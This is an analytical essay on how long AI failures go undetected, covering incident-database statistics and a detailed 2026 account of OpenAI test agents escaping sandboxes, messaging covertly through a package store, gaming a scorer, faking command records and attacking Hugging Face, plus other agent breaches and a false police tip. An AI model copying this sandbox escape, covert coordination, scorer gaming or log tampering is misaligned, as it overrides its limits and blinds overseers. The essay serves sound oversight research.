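Eight quiet weeks have lowered the developer's estimated probability of a problem from 50 per cent to 42. Lowering it to 5 per cent would take 497 quiet days, and at one release every 66.5 days the developer would have released seven more models by then. The 50 per cent starting point is an assumption, and a developer with good tests before release might start much lower. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged at the launch of Astra that it is still uncertain how a new model behaves once released, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

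The same reasoning applies to many small failures that begin independently of one another. If the developer would find each one immediately, finding none in eight weeks rules out an expected number above three with 95 per cent confidence. If only 15 per cent are found by the end of the eight weeks, the limit rises to 3 / 0.15, or 20, so the developer could find none even though about twenty had occurred.

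*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports, with the collision reports that companies testing self-driving cars in California must file within ten days. In more than half of the months compared, the database had no incident involving a self-driving car, although the companies had reported at least one collision in each of those months. When a type of harm has no recorded incidents, the paper recommends treating this as "absence of evidence" rather than as evidence that the harm has not occurred.

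Delay explains little of that gap. Shifting one series against the other by up to six months never produced a statistically significant match, so many collisions seem never to have interested a journalist. Some were presumably trivial, but this is another reason to distrust an absence of reports, because the delay model assumes that somebody eventually finds every failure.

A period with no reported failures is better evidence about failures that people notice at once than about those they notice later. A developer could apply the model separately to each kind of failure, using its own detection lag, and might then have good reason to be confident about crashes but almost none to be confident about embezzlement.

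### What the model leaves out

The model counts every failure equally, whether it is a misspelt invoice or a theft. Adding up the harm would be more useful, but only if severe failures surface about as quickly as mild ones. They might surface faster, because people notice large losses, or slower, because a system or a person may have hidden them.

It also assumes that harm builds up day by day until the developer corrects the failure, but some harm happens all at once. If an agent publishes a hospital's patient records on day 0, finding out on day 5 instead of day 117 may prevent another leak, but it can't undo the first. For a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens, only its probability matters, not *L* or *R*.

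Fixes may also fail. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and that after a failed attempt it takes another full *L* + *R* days to notice and try again. The expected time until a fix works is then (*L* + *R*) / *q*. If *L* + *R* is 131 days, the expected time is 164 days with a success rate of 80 per cent and 262 days with a rate of 50 per cent. Even these estimates may be too short if, as Wentworth fears, some repairs teach the system to fail in ways that people are less likely to spot, since the second lag would then be longer than the first. They could also be too long, because the model treats failures as independent, whereas engineers who find one often learn where to look for others.

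Finally, real lags vary much more than an exponential distribution predicts. In an exponential distribution with a median of 117 days, a quarter of lags are below 49 days and a quarter are above 234. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, a quarter of the gaps were 5 days or less and a quarter were 485 days or more.

The estimate of 15 per cent is too low because so many of the gaps are very short. If the gaps were detection lags, a failure more than 5 days old would have at least a 25 per cent chance of having been found, and one less than 117 days old would have at most a 50 per cent chance. Averaged over the 56-day interval, the share found would be between 23 and 48 per cent. The developer would still be missing more than half of its recent failures, though perhaps fewer than 85 per cent.

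The long gaps have the opposite effect. Under the exponential, half of the failures still hidden after 117 days would surface within the next 117, but in the incident data, half of the cases still unrecorded at that point took at least another 368 days. Long gaps also raise the mean delay, and therefore the number of failures hidden at any time. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, which allows for a few very long delays, fitted the delays better than an exponential. The curve's median is about 17 days, but the mean delay in their data was 170. An exponential with that median has a mean of 25 days, so using it in Little's law would underestimate the number of hidden failures by a factor of about seven. Incident databases are also right-truncated, so the true delays are probably even longer.

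## How long do AI failures go unseen on the public record?

No published list of AI failures gives both the day each failure began and the day someone able to act on it recognised it. Researchers working from public records in 2026 calculated median delays of 117 days, three days and one day. These figures differ mainly because they measure different things, and only the three-day figure is meant to measure detection lag.

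### What took 117 days?

The 117-day figure comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who studied whether companies had warned investors about AI risks before those risks led to harm. They merged three databases: the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, whose editors choose the entries, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which groups news reports about AI. The merged data contained 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, about two thirds of them from the OECD's monitor.

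The researchers had to date each incident to compare it with what the company had told investors by then. They used a language model to search each record and the articles it cited for the day the harm began. This produced a start date for 4,276 incidents, fewer than half. The median gap between the start date and the record date (the date under which a database lists the incident) was 117 days.

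The record date is only a stand-in for the day of detection, and its meaning differs between the three databases. In the OECD's monitor, it is the day a news report appeared, by which time somebody had already noticed the harm, perhaps months before. In the other two, it is meant to be the date of the event itself. At the water company, the double fees began on day 0 and the head of billing recognised them on day 47. If a newspaper had run the story on day 80, the OECD's monitor would have listed it under day 80, while an editor at another database might have chosen day 0. The gap between the start of the harm and the record date would then be either 80 days or zero, although the actual detection lag was 47 days.

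The start date marks the beginning of the harm rather than the failure. The language model was instructed not to count a product's release, or a flaw that nobody had exploited yet, as the start. If an agent has a fault for three months before it first hurts anyone, the gap leaves out those three months.

The median also depends on the mix of incidents. People misusing AI, for example to run scams or spread fake videos, account for 43 per cent of the 9,001 incidents, while safety failures and limitations of the systems themselves account for 13 per cent. Unless the dated incidents are very unlike the rest, the median reflects how long misuse takes to come to light at least as much as how long developers take to find faults.

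### Silent failures that people found within days

Bajaj tried to record detection times. Bajaj's paper covers 36 public incidents, drawn from court documents, regulators' files, company post-mortems, academic papers and the press, and classes 19 of them (53 per cent) as silent failures.

| Kind of failure | Public incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0 | 2 hours |
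| Integration of the model with other software | 10 | 4 | 2 days |
| Safety and compliance, such as leaked personal data | 13 | 8 | 3 days |
| Drift, when a model's outputs change without notice | 4 | 2 | 5 days |
| Evaluation, when the tests or monitors are themselves faulty | 5 | 5 | 30 days |
| All | 36 | 19 | 3 days |

The order makes sense because users notice a dead server at once, whereas a faulty evaluation can't be relied on to reveal its own fault. But the 30-day figure for evaluation rests on five incidents, and the paper overstates the gap between infrastructure and evaluation as six orders of magnitude, when 30 days is 360 times as long as 2 hours.

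The detection times also seem inconsistent with Bajaj's definition of silent failures, which says that they surface weeks to months later. More than half of the incidents are silent, yet the median detection time is three days. In the safety and compliance class, at least seven of the thirteen incidents came to light within three days, and only five were not silent, so at least two silent failures must have surfaced that quickly.

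This is possible because users can find failures that an operator's monitors miss. In March 2023, developers who used OpenAI's GPT-4 noticed that it had begun to follow instructions differently and write code in a different style. No alert had fired, but the developers compared their observations on a forum, and Bajaj puts the detection time at about a week. Thousands of attentive users may notice a silent failure quickly, so the 53 per cent figure does not measure how many failures go unseen for months.

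Bajaj's figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of failures that are silent either. Bajaj looked for incidents with documented harm, and failures that end up in court are not representative of all failures. One of the sources is the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, which dates from 1999 and is not AI in the usual sense. Even a random sample of 36 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 68 per cent for the true share.

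Bajaj wrote the paper alone and assigned all the labels. An engineer independently classified 20 incidents and agreed with Bajaj on the kind of failure every time, but he received only the definitions of the six kinds, so his agreement is not evidence for the accuracy of the detection times.

Another 14 incidents in the paper are composites, which Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns at companies, though the abstract calls all 50 incidents "real-world". The 53 per cent figure excludes the composites, but they are the only evidence for the sixth kind of failure, which is failure by the organisation around the system, such as not setting up the right alert. The abstract describes this kind as entirely silent, while a table in the paper describes it as only delayed. Neither label is very informative, because there is no public case to check it against.

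### Why would a car crash take 170 days?

Public records can show a long delay even when people detect a failure immediately. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between events and the reports of them. People at the scene notice a crash when it happens, so nearly all of that delay must have come after detection. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day, presumably because they spread in public and someone has usually recognised a fake by the time it makes the news.

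Their model, which borrows from public health, corrects the raw incident counts in three steps.

The model treats the delay between a self-driving car incident and its report as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the delay in days follows a bell curve, here with a mean *μ* of 2.84 and a standard deviation *σ* of 2.59. On this curve, 59 per cent of the incidents that will ever be reported are in the database after 30 days, 74 per cent after 90 days and 88 per cent after a year. If the database holds three crashes from a month ago, the eventual total for that date is likely to be about five.

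The researchers next divided the counts by exposure, so that having more cars on the road wouldn't make each car look more dangerous. For self-driving cars, they used the mileage that California publishes. Deepfakes have no such figure, so they counted the stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to eight deepfake tools, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. They also used Google searches to adjust the deepfake numbers for public attention. They then looked for lasting shifts in the corrected numbers.

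The adjustments can change the results considerably. Raw counts of deepfake incidents stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023, but the corrected series shifts in March 2022. The reporting delay was only one day, so the year's difference must come from the adjustments for exposure and attention. GitHub stars are a crude measure of how many people make deepfakes, though the shift remained under several changes to the assumptions.

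For self-driving cars, the researchers could check the result against California's collision reports. They assigned each month a phase, such as "rapid expansion", once using the news-based database and once using the official reports. The two classifications agreed in 15 per cent of months, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. The researchers concluded that experts have to use their own knowledge of the technology to interpret the model's output.

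The long delays are a further weakness. The mean of a log-normal curve is

e^(*μ* + *σ*²/2) = e^(2.84 + 3.35) ≈ 490 days

which is almost three times the 170 days in the data. Either the curve exaggerates the longest delays or some of them haven't ended yet. Little's law uses the mean lag, so any estimate of the number of hidden failures would be just as uncertain.

### Where incidents drop out

A failure reaches a public database only if somebody detects it, attributes it to an AI system, records it and discloses it, and the database then captures it. If each of these five stages lost half of the remaining failures, about 3 in 100 would reach the database. The real losses are surely uneven, and they affect which failures we see as well as how many.

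The public record leaves out the failures that matter most here, the ones nobody has found. Bajaj suspects that faulty evaluations are especially common among them, because a court is unlikely to hear about a test that missed something.

Other failures go unreported because the victims don't know that AI was involved. A woman whose bank turns down her loan may never learn that a model scored her application. Many incidents that do reach the databases can't be traced to a company. Allmendinger and colleagues could name neither a provider nor a user of the AI system for 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents in the merged data.

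Small, repeated losses tend to disappear at the record-keeping stage. The clerk at the water company refunded a customer and closed the ticket, and even a hundred such tickets would not have amounted to an incident. Failures also tend to disappear when their only trace is in logs that the operator deletes after a month.

Companies have the most say over disclosure. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' filings with the American securities regulator, the company itself reported 33. Few laws require companies to disclose more. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the EU requires certain providers to report serious incidents, while the laws of California and, from 2027, New York cover only the most serious events at a few leading developers. None of these laws requires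 the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

Databases that rely on the news capture what journalists find interesting. According to Mengesha and colleagues, this favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over harms that are chronic or spread thinly across many people. Their main example is conversations in which Americans talk to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and the chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them. For 2025, they estimated that there were 4 million such conversations and found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, six of them about individual people.

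Mengesha and colleagues based that estimate on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and on its figures for how often its models respond badly. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users. Many of those conversations may also have done no lasting harm, so the database's editors didn't overlook 4 million incidents. But a harm like this has no single date. Mengesha and colleagues assume that ChatGPT's default model handled about 60 per cent of such conversations badly from January 2024 until July 2025, and OpenAI published the figures behind their estimate only in October 2025. If they are right, the failure was at its worst for a year and a half before outsiders could estimate its scale, and the 12 database entries don't show that delay.

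### Which way do the biases push?

The apparent lag is too short for some reasons and too long for others.

| What happens in the data | Effect on the apparent lag |
|---|---|
| Failures that nobody has found are missing, including recent ones that will surface later (right truncation) | Shorter |
| Companies notice some failures at once and fix them without telling anyone | Longer, because the quickest detections are missing |
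| Failures that last longer hurt more people and attract more reporters | Longer, because slow detections are over-represented |
| The press reports a harm some time after people recognise it | Longer |
| A database lists an incident under the day it happened | Shorter, possibly zero |
| The researchers treat a start date of "2024" as 1 January 2024 | Longer, by about six months on average if such harms begin evenly through the year |
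| An article says "since at least November", and the start date becomes November | Shorter |
| Editors take months to add an entry | Longer if the lag runs to the date of entry, but no effect on the 117 days |

There is no reason to expect these to cancel out. For failures that people eventually find and publicise, 117 days probably overstates the detection lag, since journalists can write about a harm only after someone has noticed it. Nobody can say whether it is too high or too low for all failures, including those that never come to light. If more than half stay hidden for good, the median lag is infinite, however quickly people find the rest.

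### What can be said about the distribution?

Detection lags range from minutes for a crashed server to months or years for faults that nobody is looking for. The type of failure seems to explain much of this variation, so a single average for "AI failures" is nearly meaningless.

The data with the 117-day median also look like a mixture of at least two groups. In a log-normal distribution, the ratio of the median to the lower quartile equals the ratio of the upper quartile to the median. Here the median is 23 times the lower quartile (5 days), but the upper quartile (485 days) is only 4 times the median. One explanation is that many harms surface within days and another large group takes months or years, with fewer in between than a single curve would predict. Different dating rules in the three databases could produce the same pattern.

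The uncertainty about detection time matters for iterative deployment because it affects how often a new model is released before a failure is fixed. With the 14-day fix and 66.5 days between releases from the GPT-5.5 example, this happens about a quarter of the time if detection takes three days, the median across Bajaj's incidents. It happens about two thirds of the time with the 30 days for evaluation faults, and always with 117 days. We can't determine from the public record which of these detection times is closest for the failures that matter most.

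An accurate estimate would need the dates of onset, first signal, recognition, correction and disclosure for every failure a company knows about, including those it fixed within an hour. Companies must already have many of these dates in their logs and support tickets. Abraham and colleagues recommend mandatory reports, with deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. This would shorten the disclosure lag but do little to speed up detection, because companies can't report a failure before they know about it. California's ten-day reporting rule works for car collisions because people notice them when they happen.

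A company could estimate how many failures nobody has found by searching the same records twice. Suppose its monitors flag 40 failures in a month of agent logs. Reviewers who haven't seen that list search the same logs and find 30 failures, 12 of which are on the list. The reviewers have therefore found 30 per cent of the failures the monitors flagged. If they were equally good at finding the others, their 30 finds are 30 per cent of the total, so the total is about 100. The two searches together found 58, which leaves about 42 hidden. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. It assumes that the searches are independent, and if the monitors and the reviewers both tend to miss the same subtle failures, the true total is higher than 100.

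## Why did signs seen in May not prevent the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's staff had seen an early form of this behaviour in late May, about six weeks earlier. Companies rarely publish the dates that would show how long a failure went unnoticed, but OpenAI has published most of them for this case.

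Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They took no payment from OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. But the agreed scope excluded the events of May, the origins of the behaviour in training, the safeguards and OpenAI's response, so OpenAI is the only source for most of the detection history. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found those limits more frightening than the details of the attack.

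### From a stray note to an attack

OpenAI gave many of its sandboxed agents a shared login to Artifactory, its internally hosted package store, so that they could fetch software. The earliest file that agents are known to have written there dates from 20 April. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were communicating through Artifactory.

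By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some cases of forbidden internet access.

A month later, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. On 26 June, agents taking the test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

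It went on until the agents overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. An alert on 5 July led responders to the administrator-level break-in, and over the next day they revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

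Agents got back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and started new message boards that day. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They used passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, and flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its servers. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

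The agents' instructions limited them to one specified flaw in each target program, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. But some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent, and let some agents reason at far greater length than its products allow. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the board.

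The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the automated scorer to check where the answers came from. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check where answers came from, so the agents could have passed by submitting the ones they already had.

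### When did the failure begin?

Counting the days until the alert of 19 July gives a different lag for each possible starting point.

| Starting point | Date | Days until 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write their first known file to Artifactory | 20 April | 90 |
| An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 12 May | 68 |
| An internal team sees messaging and forbidden internet access | about 26 May | 54 |
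| An alert leads to an investigation, but the run continues | 27 June | 22 |
| An alert leads to repairs | 5 July | 14 |
| Agents regain internet access after the repairs | 8 July | 11 |
| The compromise of Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 8 |

OpenAI had 60 days between the signs on 12 May and the start of the attack on 11 July. A person reading the agents' messages once a week would have been quick enough, provided they understood what the messages meant and could get somebody to respond. An alarm triggered only by the attack itself would have had to be very fast, because the agents went from running code on a single machine to controlling much of several clusters in under 13 hours.

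Whether the lag is counted as 68 days or 8 days also matters for iterative deployment. In the GPT-5.5 example, releases were 66.5 days apart on average, so a 68-day lag contains about one release, while an 8-day lag contains one only about an eighth of the time. GPT-5.6 launched on 9 July, within the longer period and just before the shorter one. A few of the agents in the attack were running GPT-5.6 Sol, though without the safeguards that its customers get.

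The end of the lag is debatable too, since it depends on who was able to act. If the internal team could have stopped the runs in May, the detection lag for the message board was about two weeks, and nearly everything after that was correction time. If the team lacked that authority, the lag continued. OpenAI has not said who the team told or what it could have done. Hugging Face detected the attack itself within about two days, since it was locking the agents out by 13 July. The alert at OpenAI on 19 July concerned a break-in to the company's own systems. Nobody there saw a link to Hugging Face until 20 July, so strictly OpenAI took 9 days to recognise the attack.

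### Seeing the signs and acting on them

Monitoring raised alerts about the message board on 27 June and 5 July, but OpenAI's detection had gaps. The agents built the first board with the login OpenAI had given them, so they didn't need to break in, and the activity could pass for ordinary use of the package store. OpenAI's timeline also lists no alert between the restart on 7 July and 19 July, the period when the agents were doing the most damage.

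The alert on 19 July was partly luck. Unusual activity around Artifactory's credentials triggered it while agents were breaking into OpenAI's research infrastructure, and that activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Chance also helped limit the attack. Many of the agents involved, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, when nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed these agents.

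Better sensors would not have changed the decision of 27 June, because the responders had already found the message board and the route into the network, and they knew which test was responsible. They apparently lacked a reason to see this as a failure that called for stopping the run. One plausible explanation is that ExploitGym asks models to break into software, so scanning a network may look like part of the task. The responders may also not have known that other agents had taken administrator rights the day before, since OpenAI mentions finding evidence of that only in July.

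We can't check this explanation because OpenAI's report says that the on-call staff let the run continue, but not why. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning.

On 5 July responders recognized more of the problem than before, but not all of it. They saw a security breach, competently fixed the flaws they had found, and reported the one in Artifactory to its developer. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied for containment and alignment. Engineers then gave the same impossible tasks to the same sort of agents. The earliest run in the data that Wijk and colleagues reviewed began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and agents had internet access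 again roughly three hours later.

Part of the reason is that what staff knew was not escalated. At least two groups at OpenAI knew about the board, the team that saw the messages in May and the responders of 27 June. Yet the technical report states that on 5 and 6 July, neither the board's existence nor the significance of the messages was apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. It seems to have been nobody's job to combine the evidence.

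Warnings can also reach top executives without leading to changes. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced part of a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The newspaper had seen messages, but it relied on the workers, who spoke anonymously, for the claim that no new security measures followed. Their warning was about monitoring in general, so it isn't evidence that executives knew of the message board.

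The last obstacle was identifying the source of the attack. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion, but as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Each company had part of the evidence, and they could have shared it on 17 July if either had suspected that OpenAI was the source of the attack.

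OpenAI has admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web went further than the company in its headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. An earlier response would not necessarily have prevented the attack, because OpenAI responded on 5 July and the attack still followed within a week. Making the same repairs in May might have delayed the attack, but the agents found another way out within hours in July, so they would probably have kept looking. To prevent the attack, someone would have had to treat the agents' behaviour as the problem and keep those models away from such tests until they had dealt with it.

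The signs seen in May were harder to interpret at the time than they seem in hindsight. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem in all leading models, and most cases involve nothing worse than looking up an answer. A note in a package store may have looked like another such case. But California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, as reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

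According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI itself reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the number is roughly right and many of those cases came before July, their frequency would have made any single escape easier to mistake for routine, but the company should also have recognized that its sandboxes were not reliably containing agents.

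### A model trained while the channel was open

The delay also meant that OpenAI began training several research models in May and June while agents could still reach the message board and the internet through Artifactory. One of these models, which OpenAI never intended to release, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved in the July attack.

Training reinforces a forbidden shortcut whenever the scorer accepts the result, just as RLHF favours mistakes that reviewers overlook. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a way into where OpenAI kept the original, copied the program and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time stamp, and training rewarded that too.

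After the attack, OpenAI used automated monitors to search the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. The monitors detected that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during a training run that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to agents that weren't supposed to have it, rose sharply. A count of all unauthorised messages would not have shown this rise, much as Bajaj's accuracy scores stayed level while the variety of outputs collapsed.

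This helps to explain why the repairs of early July failed. In May, engineers could have closed the channel by rebuilding a package store, which took about a day when they eventually did it. By July they also had a trained model that tended to look for such channels, and wiping the message board did not change the model. The agents that started a new board on 8 July came from the model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was open. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives.

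In the small model of iterative deployment above, the risk was that a successor might ship with its predecessor's fault. Here, the successor learned partly from the undetected behaviour. A longer detection lag gives the developer more to repair, because each further week of training can reward the behaviour again.

It is uncertain how much the open channel contributed. OpenAI says only that the rewarded cheating "may have contributed", and it has published no comparison with a model trained after the channel had closed. It believes the improvised messaging began as a side effect of teaching agents to work together through an official tool. If so, some of it might have appeared anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in, but in far smaller numbers. OpenAI had also improved its monitors knowing what to look for, so the rising curves don't prove that monitors running in June would have detected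 the behavior.

Traces of a failure can reach a later model even if it isn't trained on them. On 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, came across code and key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Agents had stolen the signing key six days earlier, but nobody had cleared away the leftover material because the theft had gone unnoticed.

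### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack. It had switched some of them off for ExploitGym to measure the models' full capabilities. The evidence for OpenAI's claim is stronger for some safeguards than for others.

OpenAI says that the classifiers that screen customers' requests for dangerous hacking would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. That is probably true, but the test consists of dangerous hacking, so they would presumably also flag an agent that was following its instructions. Their flags wouldn't show responders which of the agents had started attacking another company.

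The standard instructions and software that surround OpenAI's products seem to make its models less likely to compromise systems outside the task. In preliminary experiments after the attack, they reduced this tendency by more than 99%. If they had had the same effect in July, about seven agents would have attacked Hugging Face instead of 700. But one agent was enough to start the main message board, and more than fifty others joined it within a few hours.

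The most relevant safeguard is a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. When OpenAI ran it on records of the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. An attack that needs a long series of such actions would have trouble getting past this reviewer. But OpenAI chose records it already knew were part of the attack, and its report gives no false-alarm rate for the tens of thousands of other agents, many of which were hacking with permission.

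A reviewer also needs an accurate record of what an agent did. Wijk and colleagues found faked records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts in their data, where an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes they found were small experiments, and the steps used to set them up remained visible. OpenAI's report says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two accounts may concern different logs, but the independent investigators could not determine whether they do because the safeguards were outside their scope.

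If OpenAI's results hold up, its customers were much less likely than its researchers to encounter this behaviour. That is somewhat reassuring about the public release of GPT-5.6, but less so about internal deployment, where new models run first and often with fewer safeguards. OpenAI has since extended monitoring of chains of thought to training and testing, and given responders firmer rules for when to stop a run. The rules matter as much as the monitoring, because on 27 June a tool raised an alert and people traced it to the right test, but they let the test continue.

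## Do the mistakes of long-horizon agents surface later?

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, other developers searched their own test records and found more agents that had acted without permission, some of them months earlier. These incidents show that such behaviour can go unnoticed for months. They are weaker evidence that honest mistakes in deployed work, such as a wrong entry in a company's accounts, surface slowly, because most of the known incidents were unauthorised actions during tests or training.

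### The other agent incidents of 2026

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three cases of a Claude model breaking into a real organisation's systems, the earliest from April. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they have to break into another machine and retrieve secret information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

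In June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It opened public files and some private ones, but no personal data. Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* says that OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

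In July, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On one page, it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. AFP's *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September.

The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists several more cases. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May, after The Wall Street Journal inquired. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported crude and apparently failed attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of agents it had attributed to the company.

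The table is in order of onset, with unknown dates left blank.

| Incident | Began | Developer or tester recognised it | Affected party or government told | Public told | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) breaks into outside systems | January | August | | 9 September | Anthropic gathers transcripts for METR |
| Claude models breach three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic reviews test logs |
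| Gemini hacks three companies | May | | | 18 September | A newspaper asks Google |
| Attempts on Library and Archives Canada (developer uncertain) | 28 May | | 28 September | | Transluce investigates |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | OpenAI reviews its models' activity |
| Claude sends false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic reviews its models' activity |
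| Agents in UK government tests target real people | 25 July | 28 July | | 4 August | Security monitoring raises an alert |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | 20 September | 20 September | | Late September | Monitoring raises an alert |
| Meta model hacks another company | | | | 5 August | Meta confirms a press report |
| OpenAI agents fill a German wiki with messages | | | | 4 September | Outside researchers investigate |

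OpenAI took 54 days to notice the Medicare access, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip. The earliest April breach went unseen for 85 to 114 days, depending on when in April it happened. The January breach went unseen for 182 to 242 days. For Google, the four months between the hacks and the announcement could be detection lag, disclosure lag or both.

The delays at Anthropic mostly reflect when the company started looking, which it did because of the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, the April breaches might still be unknown. If it had come in May, a similar search would probably have found them within weeks.

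The length of the runs contributed little to the delay in detection. In a later assessment of its four breaches, Anthropic (2026) estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so nearly all of the delay came after the agents had stopped. Early detection is even more useful in long runs, because an alert in the first hour leaves time to prevent most of what would follow.

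The affected organisations were little help in finding the failures. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. In one of the breaches, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. In Philadelphia, the false tip was marked as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*, 2026). Removing the package and marking the tip as spam limited the harm, but neither showed anyone that an AI system was responsible.

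Several of these incidents may have had the same cause. All four of Anthropic's breaches happened in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. Google's and Meta's happened in tests run with Irregular too, and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) describes a configuration problem that gave the model internet access in each case. If the cause was the same throughout, understanding the January breach at the time could have spared at least seven other organisations. A detection lag at one company can therefore affect competitors that use the same supplier.

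### Two quick detections

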